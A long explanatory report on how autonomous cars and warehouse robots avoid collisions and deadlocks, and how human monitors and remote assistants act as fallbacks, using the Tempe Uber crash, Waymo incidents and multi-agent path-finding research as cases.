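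When a car wants to change lanes and another is in the way, the two compare tokens. A car gains a token each time it fails to make progress and loses them all when it moves forward. The car with the most tokens wins, and identification numbers settle ties. A car that keeps losing therefore collects tokens until it wins.

This prevents endless waiting only if traffic is light, because cars on a loop of road can still deadlock if each is waiting for the one ahead to move. Cai and colleagues rule this out by requiring the whole network to have at least two fewer cars than its smallest loop has squares, not counting junctions. If that loop has 40 such squares, the guarantee covers up to 38 cars, however large the rest of the network is.

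They ran 100 simulations on each of three maps, with more cars than the guarantee allows, and saw no collisions or deadlocks. After 250 steps, an average of 77 per cent of the cars had reached their destinations on a straight road, 36 per cent on a small grid of city blocks and 43 per cent on a large one. New cars kept entering during the runs, so many of the others may just have needed more time. The results suggest that the limit on traffic is stricter than it needs to be, but they can't prove that a busier network will never deadlock.

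The protocol also needs perfect communication, traffic lights at every junction and access to neighbouring cars' planned movements. It does not account for pedestrians or cyclists. A manufacturer could put RSS into a single car now and get some benefit from it on ordinary streets, whereas the protocol would suit a closed site where one operator controls every vehicle.

### Standards and recent revisions

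RSS left regulators to decide what drivers may assume about each other. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) took up part of that task in IEEE 2846, a technical standard published in 2022. For particular scenarios, it lists the kinds of reasonably foreseeable behaviour by other road users that developers must consider in any safety model, but it doesn't make RSS compulsory. The standard doesn't cover errors in perception and prediction, according to *WG*, the IEEE working group's web page, and following it doesn't guarantee that a car is safe overall.

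The working group has since filled some of the gaps. In April 2025 it published IEEE 3321, a guide that helps developers decide which assumptions apply as a scenario unfolds and what values to give them. An amendment, 2846a, adds lane-change scenarios and more types of road user. IEEE (2026) reported in May that the amendment's approved draft was on sale and that the formal version was due in the summer. It listed Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Aurora among the group's eight voting members. Competitors have agreed on which behaviour a car must allow for, though each company can still make more or less cautious assumptions about how hard the car ahead might brake.

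Other recent work deals with response time, which RSS treats as a fixed number. Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026), in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, studied cars that save computing power by having a remote server plan their path, which adds a delay while data travels back and forth. In 500 simulated runs of each arrangement, they timed the car's reaction to an object appearing in front of it. In 99 per cent of runs, the car responded within 0.319 seconds when it planned its own path and within 0.450 seconds when the server did. With the example values at 25 metres per second, the slower response raises the minimum gap from 51 to 56 metres.

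Dehler and colleagues therefore added a third state, "guarded", between safe and dangerous. A car is in this state when its gap is too short for the slower remote planning but still long enough for the car to switch back to its own planning. It keeps using the server but starts its own planner at a low rate, which cuts the switching time from 96 to 54 milliseconds. If the gap shrinks further, the car switches to its own planner and responds. In eight test drives on public roads in Ulm, Germany, the car entered the guarded state and returned to safe seven times without having to switch. Six times it went from guarded to dangerous with its own planner already running, and four times it went straight from safe to dangerous, so it could not start its planner beforehand.

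Dehler and colleagues' choice of response time weakens the guarantee. The RSS proof requires a limit that the car never exceeds, but at ten planning cycles a second, a limit met in 99 per cent of cycles is exceeded about once every ten seconds. They consider this acceptable because the next cycle comes only 0.1 seconds later and will probably be on time. At 25 metres per second, however, an extra 0.1 seconds adds about 4 metres to the gap the car needs.

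## People as the fallback for driverless cars

RSS can protect a car only from hazards that the car's sensors and software have recognised. Developers have relied on people to handle the rest. At first, a safety driver sat behind the wheel, watching the road and ready to take over. Companies that have since removed the safety driver still employ remote staff to give a car guidance when its software requests it.

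### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving the car at about 44 mph (71 km/h), with a safety driver behind the wheel. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

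| Seconds to impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; software labels her a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Label switches between "other" and "vehicle" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Label changes to "bicycle", not in the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Label changes to "other", partly in the car's path; software plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
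| 1.2 | Label changes back to "bicycle", now fully in the car's path; software holds off braking for one second | Still looking down |
| 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the steering wheel |

The radar detected the woman from about 350 feet (107 metres) away, early enough for the car to stop. But the software predicted an object's path partly from its label, and it discarded the object's past positions every time the label changed. It therefore kept treating her as a new, stationary object, or as a vehicle or bicycle travelling along the next lane. Uber's engineers also hadn't programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software could have predicted her path only if it had consistently tracked her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

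When the software finally recognised an emergency, it delayed its response for a second. Uber had designed it to pause whenever a hazard called for very hard braking, because the engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over, but the software didn't alert the driver when the pause began. The car travelled about 19 metres in that second. After the pause, the software was allowed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. It was too late for that, so the software didn't brake hard, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph. Hard braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

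The car, a Volvo, had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them. Aviation authorities dealt with a similar conflict after Überlingen by ranking the two sources of instructions, whereas Uber removed one. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Assuming the sensors worked perfectly, Volvo's system would have avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. When Uber resumed testing, it changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's braking on. It also made the software keep an object's history when the label changed, and phased out the one-second pause.

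So avoiding a crash depended entirely on the safety driver, who was streaming a video on her phone for the whole trip. She spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the phone, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

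The Board named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's weak supervision of its drivers as a contributing factor. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. A camera faced the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Uber's cars had covered that route about 50,000 times, and this driver had completed it 73 times with the software in control. People tend to stop checking a machine that has performed well for that long, which the Board calls automation complacency, and they become less likely to catch its rare failures as it becomes more reliable.

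### Why people are poor monitors

Psychologists have known since the 1940s that even people who try hard to keep watch get worse at it. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force found that trained radar operators on long patrols were increasingly failing to notice submarines, and asked the scientist Norman Mackworth to find out why. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes the test he designed. A pointer moved around a plain white surface, one step every second. The observer had to report each time it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes.

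*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter, reports that the accuracy of Mackworth's observers fell by about 10 per cent after half an hour and then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. This decline is called the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments, it was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. A half-hour break fully restored the performance of Mackworth's observers. A telephone message urging them to try harder also helped a good deal, but warning them to expect more signals at a certain time made no difference.

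The 10 per cent loss may understate the problem for safety drivers, because Mackworth's observers had something to report every 100 seconds on average. A safety driver may go for days without needing to intervene, and people detect fewer signals when signals are rarer. According to the review chapter, much of the decline in detection often comes from a change in judgement, as people learn that signals are rare and want more evidence before they respond. For a safety driver, that would mean waiting a moment longer to see whether the car was going to brake.

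Mishler and Chen later found the same pattern in simulated driving. In *Boring but Demanding*, they had 117 people watch a 45-minute video of a partly automated drive and respond whenever an oncoming vehicle crossed the centre line. As the drive went on, participants responded more slowly and missed more of these vehicles. Performance declined less among those who also had to answer occasional general-knowledge questions than among those who had no questions or had questions about the road. This suggests that short, unrelated breaks can help a supervisor, but not that watching videos on a phone for the whole trip would.

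In a 2019 study that Rice Magazine describes, people supervising a simulated automated car caught at best about 88 per cent of hazards, even in the first ten minutes. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018) reports an earlier experiment in which participants detected far fewer hazards as a 40-minute drive went on and found the work both stressful and dull.

How far these results apply to real roads is less certain. Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016), in *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*, listed 18 features of the classic vigilance experiments and looked for them in studies of driving. On average, the driving tasks clearly shared only 36 per cent of the features, and the published descriptions didn't give enough detail to judge another 46 per cent. The psychologist Peter Hancock goes further, arguing that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of the laboratory. *Understanding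 vigilance and its decrement* counters this with evidence that people also miss more events over time in realistic studies of automated driving and in military monitoring. This evidence is fairly convincing, but participants watching a video can't crash, so they may try less hard than real drivers.

The vigilance decrement doesn't fully explain the Tempe crash either. The safety driver was already looking at her phone early in the trip, rather than watching carefully and gradually tiring. But the experiments suggest that a more conscientious driver would have reduced the risk without removing it.

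### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, carries passengers without a safety driver. When one of its cars encounters an ambiguous situation, it can send a question to a remote worker, who answers without driving the car. This remote assistance largely avoids the vigilance problem, because the staff don't have to watch an uneventful road. But they do have to answer quickly, and how quickly they can answer depends on how many cars send questions at once.

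On 20 December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars had a fixed rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm it was safe to go. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for answers on streets that were already jammed, and Waymo eventually suspended the service and had its cars pull over.

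Waymo's account doesn't give the number of requests or how long cars waited, but an invented example shows how quickly a queue can grow. Suppose ten people are on duty and each takes 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can answer 20 a minute. On a normal evening the cars send five a minute, and somebody is nearly always free. If the lights go out and the cars start sending 30 a minute, the queue grows by ten requests every minute.

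| Minutes after the lights go out | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 2.5 minutes |
| 15 | 150 | 7.5 minutes |
| 30 | 300 | 15 minutes |

The staff answer as fast as before, but the wait grows while requests exceed their capacity. Even if the power returns after half an hour and requests drop back to five a minute, the staff need another 20 minutes to clear the queue. In reality, each waiting request may also be a car stopped in the road, which can block other robotaxis that then need help.

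Planning for average demand fails when many cars need help for the same reason. On a normal day, cars run into unrelated problems, such as roadworks in different parts of town, so their requests for help are spread out. In a blackout, hundreds of cars need help at once. People who approve the actions of software agents can face similar surges in requests.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power failures so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. In the invented example, if the cars could settle two-thirds of their questions themselves, only ten requests a minute would reach the staff and no backlog would form. Hiring enough people for the worst hour of the year would cost far more, and most of them would usually have nothing to do. But Waymo's change also removes a human check. Waymo could show that this was safe by publishing how often the staff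 had told a car not to go when it would otherwise have gone.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith asks what a car should do while it waits. On the industry's scale of automation, a Level 4 car handles all the driving within its permitted area and can bring itself to a safe stop. Smith says a car that simply pauses in a lane of moving traffic, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs at Level 3, which relies on a person being available to take over. He also points out that the cars couldn't have received any help if the power failure had knocked out wireless networks.

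### When cautious cars block each other

Photographs from the blackout showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Smith suggests that staff may have to free particular cars first to clear such a jam, which is hard if the system handles each car separately without tracking the group.

A much smaller incident that month, in which two Waymo cars touched on a dead-end street, raised the same problem. When a space is too tight for two cars to pass or turn at once, one has to wait while the other moves. Two cautious human drivers usually manage this because one is less patient, or waves the other on. Two cars with identical software may respond to each other in the same way, so both keep waiting, or both start moving when they see the other stop. Making each car more cautious doesn't help, because they need a tie-breaker, like the transponder addresses in TCAS. Waymo could give its own cars a similar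 rule, but a robotaxi facing another company's car would need one that both companies had agreed on.

### A wrong answer in Austin

Remote staff can also answer promptly but wrongly. On 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

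The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Four human drivers had already gone past, and another behind the car followed it. Nobody was hurt.

The software had behaved correctly until it got the answer. As with the helicopter instructor's "in sight" over the Potomac, one short reply removed a protection that had been working, but here the car had cameras pointed at the bus. The wrong "no" sent the car past children boarding, when a wrong "yes" would only have kept an empty car waiting a little longer. It would make sense to require a second person to agree before a car stopped for a school bus can move off. That would add to the queue in an emergency like the blackout, so Waymo would have to reserve it for questions where a wrong answer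 could be this serious.

The NTSB hadn't yet explained why the worker made the mistake, which was only part of the problem. Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again before its signals had ended. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the update had worked. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

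### When police change the rules

A driverless car can request human help only if it detects that something is unusual. Police officers and road crews often replace the normal traffic rules on the spot, and in 2026 Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to follow the new ones.

On 8 May 2026, officers directing traffic by hand at a junction signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. According to the recall filing, as recounted in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, passing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. A human driver knows that an order to stop still applies when the officer is out of view, but Waymo's software apparently didn't retain the order, much as Uber's had discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions. Waymo finished updating its cars on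 6 November and filed the recall on 19 November.

Waymo filed a second recall the same day, over closed freeway lanes. AutoSpies counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction zone on U.S. Route 101. The next day, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were creating a traffic break. In a traffic break, patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Hogan found the first one confusing but stayed behind the patrol car, as most drivers would.

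California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway rides across the country the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). On 20 November it was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes.

Waymo had already tried to fix this in June, when it recalled nearly 3,900 cars over similar incidents in April and May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives two reasons why a car might enter a construction zone at speed. It might fail to recognise the zone, or it might give too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. Remote staff can't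 help much in the first case, because a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one won't request help. Cars running the same software can also misread the same row of cones and enter the zone one after another, whereas a human driver may read the cones correctly even if the previous driver didn't.

### Waymo's crash record

These failures come from a fleet that crashes much less often than human drivers do. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reports Waymo's figures up to the end of 2025. Compared with human drivers in the same cities, its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes that caused injuries, 83 per cent fewer that set off an airbag and 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians.

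Understanding AI also reviewed the 78 crashes involving a driverless Waymo between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026 in which somebody was hurt or an airbag went off. Waymo's cars probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time. In 48 of the crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 24 more, somebody ran into it from another direction. In two, nothing touched the Waymo, and in the remaining four the fault was mixed or unclear.

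When a Waymo did make a mistake, it had almost always been too cautious. In October 2025, a routing error sent a car that wasn't cleared for freeways onto Route 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane, about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it safely. After more than two minutes, a fifth swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. In Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, and the car braked hard, ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes.

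A driverless car that is waiting for a person to decide can usually stop safely on a quiet street, but a stopped car is dangerous on a freeway or when its wheel is on someone's foot. The Tempe car had the opposite fault. Its designers were so wary of needless braking that it didn't brake when it had to.

In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica during the morning drop-off. It was the only crash in the review in which a moving Waymo hit somebody and may have been partly to blame. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 to 6 mph, faster than a human could have. Understanding AI thought it was unclear whether the car should already have been going more slowly.

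The review ended in March 2026, before the collision at the police-directed junction and most of the construction-zone incidents, in which the cars went ahead when they should have held back. Crash counts would miss most of those incidents anyway, along with the school bus incidents in Austin, because nobody was in the way. Waymo's low crash rate is strong evidence of safety in ordinary driving, which makes up nearly all of its miles. It is much weaker evidence of safety in a closed lane with workers in it, which a car rarely meets and where one mistake could kill several people.

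## Warehouse robots, planned paths and local avoidance

Unlike a robotaxi company, a warehouse operator usually controls every robot on its floor and can keep most other traffic off it, so it can choose fairly freely between traffic rules, central planning and robots that detect and avoid each other. Amazon, the largest operator, runs more than a million robots, according to Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026). Many of them carry whole shelves of goods to workstations, where workers pick out the items.

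Researchers usually treat the floor as a grid of cells. In each step, a robot moves to a neighbouring cell or waits. Two robots may not be in the same cell, and they may not swap cells, because they would have to drive through each other. Finding paths that obey these rules is called multi-agent path finding. In the lifelong version, robots keep getting new destinations, and the aim is to complete as many tasks as possible. *Stress-Relief Annealing* (2026) uses this version to improve warehouse layouts.

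Suppose robot A is driving east and robot B is driving north. Each would need four steps to reach its destination if it were alone, but on the second step both would enter the cell where their routes cross.

### One-way lanes

Shoham and Tennenholtz's simplest traffic law is for robots that can't detect each other. Every robot must keep moving along a single winding track that passes through every cell of the grid and ends where it began. All the robots move at the same speed, so they never collide. But a robot that needs to reach the cell just behind it has to go almost all the way round, which takes 9,999 steps on a 100-by-100 grid.

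Their second law assumes that a robot can see one cell away. It lays a coarse network of one-way lanes over the floor, with neighbouring lanes running in opposite directions. At a junction, the robot that arrives first goes first. If two arrive together, the one travelling along a column has priority. B therefore crosses while A waits one step, so A needs five steps instead of four, plus any time it loses restarting.

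One-way lanes also cause detours. In a square loop with junctions four cells apart, a robot that wants the cell just behind it must travel 15 cells. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that a trip of t steps takes at most about t + 2n steps under their law, where n is the width of the grid. Most of the extra time is a compulsory wait near the destination, which keeps the robots there apart. On the grid of 100 by 100 cells, a trip that takes a robot 100 steps alone could take about 300, which is still far less than nearly 10,000. The law requires robots to see only one cell away.

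The law's compulsory wait is unnecessary if robots can start again quickly after a stop. When the first move after a stop takes 1.5 times as long as a normal one, a trip takes only about 1.5 times as long as it would for a robot moving alone. Shoham and Tennenholtz concluded that good acceleration might be more valuable to robots than sophisticated communication.

These guarantees apply only to nearly empty floors. Under the second law, the number of robots can grow only with the square root of the grid's width, so those 10,000 cells can hold roughly ten robots. A stricter law allows almost 100 and gets each to its goal within 400 steps, but gives robots less freedom to combine several errands in one trip. *On the Automatic Synthesis of Social Laws for Mobile Robots* (Benyitzhak and Tennenholtz, 1997) presents an algorithm that generates traffic laws for floors with obstacles, as long as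 no single cell is the only link between two parts of the floor.

### Planning every path centrally

A central planner knows where every robot is going, so it can use each lane in both directions and make a robot wait only when another is actually coming. One well-known method is conflict-based search, which Guni Sharon and colleagues described in a 2015 paper. It would handle A and B as follows:

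1. Find the shortest path for each robot as if it were alone. A and B need four steps each, or eight in total.
2. Look for a conflict. Both robots are in the crossing at step 2.
3. Make two copies of the plan. In one, ban A from the crossing at step 2. In the other, ban B. Find a new path for the banned robot only. In either copy it waits for one step, which brings the total to nine.
4. Take the copy with the lowest total and check it again. If it has no conflicts, use it. Otherwise, split it in the same way.

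Any plan that works must keep at least one of the two robots out of the crossing at step 2, so the two copies cover every solution. The search always continues with the copy that has the shortest plan, so the first plan it finds without a conflict is the shortest one that works.

Each conflict can double the number of copies, so twenty separate conflicts can produce more than a million. Better software can avoid many of these copies, but optimal path finding is NP-hard, so in general it is at least as hard as designing a useful social law.

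One proof of this uses the same true-or-false puzzle. A floor can be laid out so that each variable is represented by a robot with two equally short routes, one for true and one for false. Each clause is represented by another robot, which can arrive on time only if at least one of those choices leaves it an open route. A planner that could always find the fastest plan quickly could therefore solve the puzzle quickly. On an ordinary grid, it is much easier to find a plan that works but may not be the fastest.

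Conflict-based search doesn't scale to hundreds of robots, as Eder, Emmanouil and colleagues note in *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026), so large warehouses use faster planners that produce good but not necessarily optimal plans. Another option, described in *Adaptive-Horizon Conflict-Based Search for Closed-Loop Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2026), is to limit the search by capping the planning time at each step, then plan again as the robots move. In that paper's tests, the robots generally completed more tasks when the planner had more time.

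### When a robot runs late

In the plan for A and B, B is in the crossing at step 2 and A at step 3. If B starts one step late, it also reaches the crossing at step 3, and a plan that was free of collisions now leads to one if neither robot adjusts its timing. On a busy floor, B's delay may also upset its timing with every other robot it was due to pass.

The usual remedy is to keep the planned order but let robots run late. The software replaces "A enters the crossing at step 3" with "A enters the crossing after B has left". It sets a condition like this for every cell that two robots share and links the conditions in an action dependency graph. A robot then moves only when the robots due to go before it have gone. The order is a fixed rule, but the system has to monitor every robot's progress to apply it.

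This prevents the collision however late B is, but A may have to wait a long time. *From Real-Time Planning to Reliable Execution* (2026) tested industrial fleets of forklifts, shelf-carrying robots and robots with arms. In its simulations, each task had a 2 per cent chance that human interference would stop the robot for 120 seconds. At that rate, a fleet doing 500 tasks an hour would have about ten such stops in that time. If B is the robot that stops, A waits for up to two minutes, and so does any robot due to follow A.

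More flexible systems can switch the order and let A go first, but only after checking the rest of the plan. If B now has to wait for A at one crossing while A still has to wait for B at an earlier one, neither can move.

Switching the order doesn't help if B has stopped in the middle of the crossing, because A then needs a different route. *Should I Replan?* (2026) points out that after a long delay, even an originally optimal plan can take longer to finish than a new one. Replanning at every step would be simplest, but it can lead to livelock, in which robots keep changing course without making progress. *Should I Replan?* therefore trains software to predict from the state of the plan when a new one would be worthwhile.

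People and other companies' vehicles are harder to handle because the planned order doesn't include them. *Conflict Mitigation in Shared Environments using Flow-Aware Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2026) describes a way to route robots away from places where such traffic is likely to delay them. This reduces encounters, but a robot that does meet a person still needs a way to avoid them.

### Avoiding each other on the move

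Robots can also steer around whatever they detect, without a shared plan. In the 1990s, Paolo Fiorini and Zvi Shiller developed the velocity obstacle, the set of all combinations of speed and direction that would make a robot hit another robot that keeps its current course and speed. The robot chooses a velocity outside that set, as close as possible to its preferred velocity.

To find the set, the software treats A as a point and enlarges B by A's radius. The enlarged B covers a certain angle as seen from A. If A's velocity relative to B points inside that angle, the two will collide.

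Suppose robots A and B are round, 0.8 metres across, and moving at 1 metre per second, each 2 metres from the point where their paths cross. Relative to B, A is heading straight for B's centre at about 1.4 metres per second. That relative velocity has to change by at least 0.4 metres per second for them to avoid a collision.

If each robot made the whole correction, its original course would soon be clear again. Both would return to their original courses, be on a collision course again, and turn away once more. Jur van den Berg, Ming Lin and Dinesh Manocha solved this in 2008 by having each robot make half of the correction, which is called reciprocal avoidance. In the example, each changes its velocity by 0.2 metres per second. A bears left and speeds up slightly, B slows down, and A passes in front. Neither has to stop, whereas on the grid one had to wait for a whole step.

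The robots must agree on which one passes in front. Either order works equally well, but they need a tie-breaker, as TCAS does, because if both tried to go first, both would speed up and remain on a collision course.

Reciprocal avoidance works well in open space but fails in a narrow aisle. If robots A and B enter opposite ends of an aisle one robot wide, neither can move sideways, so each slows down to do its share of the avoiding, and they stop facing each other. Standing still is safe, and reversing would take either robot farther from its goal, so both stay where they are. If other robots have followed them in, A and B can't reverse anyway.

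Two robots that enter an aisle from opposite ends can deadlock unless one waits outside. Local avoidance may not prevent this, because the robots may be too far apart for it to react when they enter. A one-way rule prevents them from meeting head-on. A central planner can instead hold one robot at the entrance until the other comes out, which keeps the aisle usable in both directions.

Amazon divides the work similarly. On its main storage floors, a central coordinator assigns tasks to the robots, according to *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper by Amazon Robotics. Amazon's Proteus robots, which work near people, use sensors to detect and avoid objects in front of them, according to FreightWaves' *Robots drive $10B Amazon investment for European fulfillment centers*.

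### Making another robot move

A middle course is to plan only each robot's next step but let one robot make another move out of its way. Priority inheritance with backtracking (PIBT), developed by Keisuke Okumura and colleagues, does this by ranking the robots. The highest-ranked robot picks its best next cell. If another robot is there, that robot inherits the higher rank and must immediately find a cell to move to, making a third robot move if necessary. If the chain reaches a robot that has nowhere to go, the software backtracks, and the first robot tries its next-best cell. A robot's rank rises until it reaches its destination and then drops, so every robot gets a turn.

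At the crossing, B moves first if it has the higher rank, and A waits. In the narrow aisle, A can push B backwards until B exits at the other end. This resolves the deadlock, but both robots waste time because neither looked ahead before entering. If the aisle is a dead end, B has nowhere to go and A can't get past. PIBT guarantees that every robot eventually reaches its destination only if every pair of neighbouring cells is part of a loop.

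In *Online Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, Raju, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2019) put the check on board each robot instead. Their program, called an enforcer, changes the robot's planned path only if it predicts a collision. Nearby robots share their next few moves with each other. If two paths conflict, the lower-priority robot searches for a new path around those with higher priority.

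In one example, a blue robot wants to move three cells left and a green robot three cells down, and they would meet at the second step. The enforcer changes the blue robot's path to left, up, left, left and down, which takes five steps instead of three. The green robot keeps its original path. Once the green robot reaches its goal, it drops to the lowest priority, so the blue robot won't always have to give way. If a robot can't find a way around, it heads for a free cell, and any robots in its way must move, except the one with the highest priority.

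Raju and colleagues proved that every robot eventually arrives, but their limit on time spent off the intended path is loose. For 50 robots that share their next ten moves, it is 25,000 steps per robot. In tests with 50 robots on a grid of 50 by 50 cells, the enforcers took 1.67 seconds per robot to compute new paths. Settling a conflict therefore took from 1.67 seconds, if one robot had to change its path, to 83.5 seconds, if all 50 had to do so one after another. At one step per second, a ten-step forecast gives at most ten seconds' warning, so in the worst case the robots would have to stop and wait.

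That was still a big advance on an earlier approach, in which designers worked out in advance a central controller's response to every possible situation. On a comparable task, that became impractical with more than four robots on a five-by-five grid. By 2026, Eder and colleagues were planning the moves of 800 robots within one second per step. Their software ran on 16 processor cores and used the position of every robot, whereas Raju and colleagues ran theirs on an ordinary computer and let robots communicate only with others nearby. The speeds aren't directly comparable, but planning for hundreds of robots in real time is now practical.

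### What works on a crowded floor

Eder and colleagues compared three planners on a simulated floor with 819 open cells from the 2024 League of Robot Runners, a competition sponsored by Amazon Robotics. Two of the planners, Kitty Knight and No Man's Sky, were the top entries in the combined track, where teams both assign tasks and plan paths. An AI coding agent directed by Eder and colleagues produced the third, PLATM, by rewriting and testing the program for about 42 hours, at a cost of roughly $700. Each planner had one second per step, and the table gives the average number of tasks completed per step over eight runs.

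| Robots | Share of cells occupied | Kitty Knight | No Man's Sky | PLATM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12% | 1.15 | 1.07 | 1.23 |
| 200 | 24% | 2.03 | 2.01 | 2.26 |
| 400 | 49% | 2.45 | 2.98 | 3.31 |
| 700 | 85% | 1.28 | 2.61 | 2.79 |
| 800 | 98% | 1.03 | 1.58 | 2.13 |

Kitty Knight narrowly beats No Man's Sky on the emptier floors but completes less than half as many tasks as No Man's Sky with 700 robots. PLATM wins throughout, partly because it switches from planning several steps ahead for groups of robots on the emptier floors to planning one step at a time on the crowded ones. With only 19 free cells among 800 robots, a long plan for one robot depends on what hundreds of others do.

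Planning one step at a time isn't enough by itself. An early version based on standard PIBT completed only 54 tasks in 2,000 steps with 800 robots, because the robots deadlocked and the backtracking took too long. The number rose to about 2,400 once waiting robots turned in advance to face their next cell. It passed 4,000 when the planner also tested possible moves in short simulations before choosing one.

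*Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026) compared several planners on simulated layouts from Amazon and Symbotic, a warehouse automation company. PIBT, a simple one-step planner, needed the least computing time, but its robots completed clearly fewer tasks. RH-PBS, which repeatedly plans a limited number of steps ahead, was among the best on the Symbotic layout but got much worse as the floor filled up. A version that learned which robots should have priority handled the crowding better.

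Too many robots reduce throughput even with the best planner. PLATM's best result in the table is with 400 robots, and it completes fewer tasks per step with 800 than with 200. An operator with a congested floor might therefore gain more by removing robots than by improving the software.

The competition floor is also much simpler than a real one, because every move takes exactly one step and never fails. The 2026 competition added random delays and a separate track for software that handles them, according to Chen (2026), in *[2nd CFP] League of Robot Runners, 2026 Edition!*.

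Eder and colleagues, some of whom work for the warehouse equipment company KNAPP, also tested a second program, CGAR, in more realistic simulations of KNAPP warehouses. In these simulations, robots start and finish their moves at different times and can sweep into a neighbouring lane as they turn. CGAR has two layers. One proposes moves that should keep traffic flowing. The other accepts a move only if it causes no collision and leaves a way for all the robots to get back to a set of reserved positions. From there, the robots can shuffle around like the tiles in a sliding puzzle until any one of them reaches its goal. If the robot with the oldest task has been stuck for too long, the program stops normal traffic, returns the robots to the reserved positions and shuffles them until that robot reaches its goal.

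Eder and colleagues proved that CGAR prevents collisions and completes every task that isn't withdrawn or replaced, provided that the robots behave as the model assumes. The first version applied this guarantee so strictly that the robots moved almost one at a time and completed hardly any orders. In the final version, 65 robots completed 775 orders an hour in two-hour simulations, compared with 488 for KNAPP's tuned software. Eder and colleagues admit that programs written like CGAR become tangled and hard for people to check. This is less worrying in the layer that proposes moves than in the layer that accepts them, because a bad proposal can slow traffic but shouldn't cause a collision or permanent deadlock.

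Amazon operates on a much larger scale but has published less about its results. In 2025 it announced that DeepFleet, a set of AI models that coordinates its robots, would improve their travel time by 10 per cent, and it now says that it has. The *DeepFleet* paper tests how well four models predict robot traffic over the next 60 seconds, but doesn't test the 10 per cent figure. On seven days of data from seven floors that the models hadn't seen in training, the best model's estimate of the share of time that robots lose to congestion was off by 3.4 per cent. Such a forecast could help a planner send robots around a jam before it forms, but without a published comparison of the same floors with and without DeepFleet, it's impossible to tell how much of the improvement comes from the models.

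## Coding agents in a shared repository

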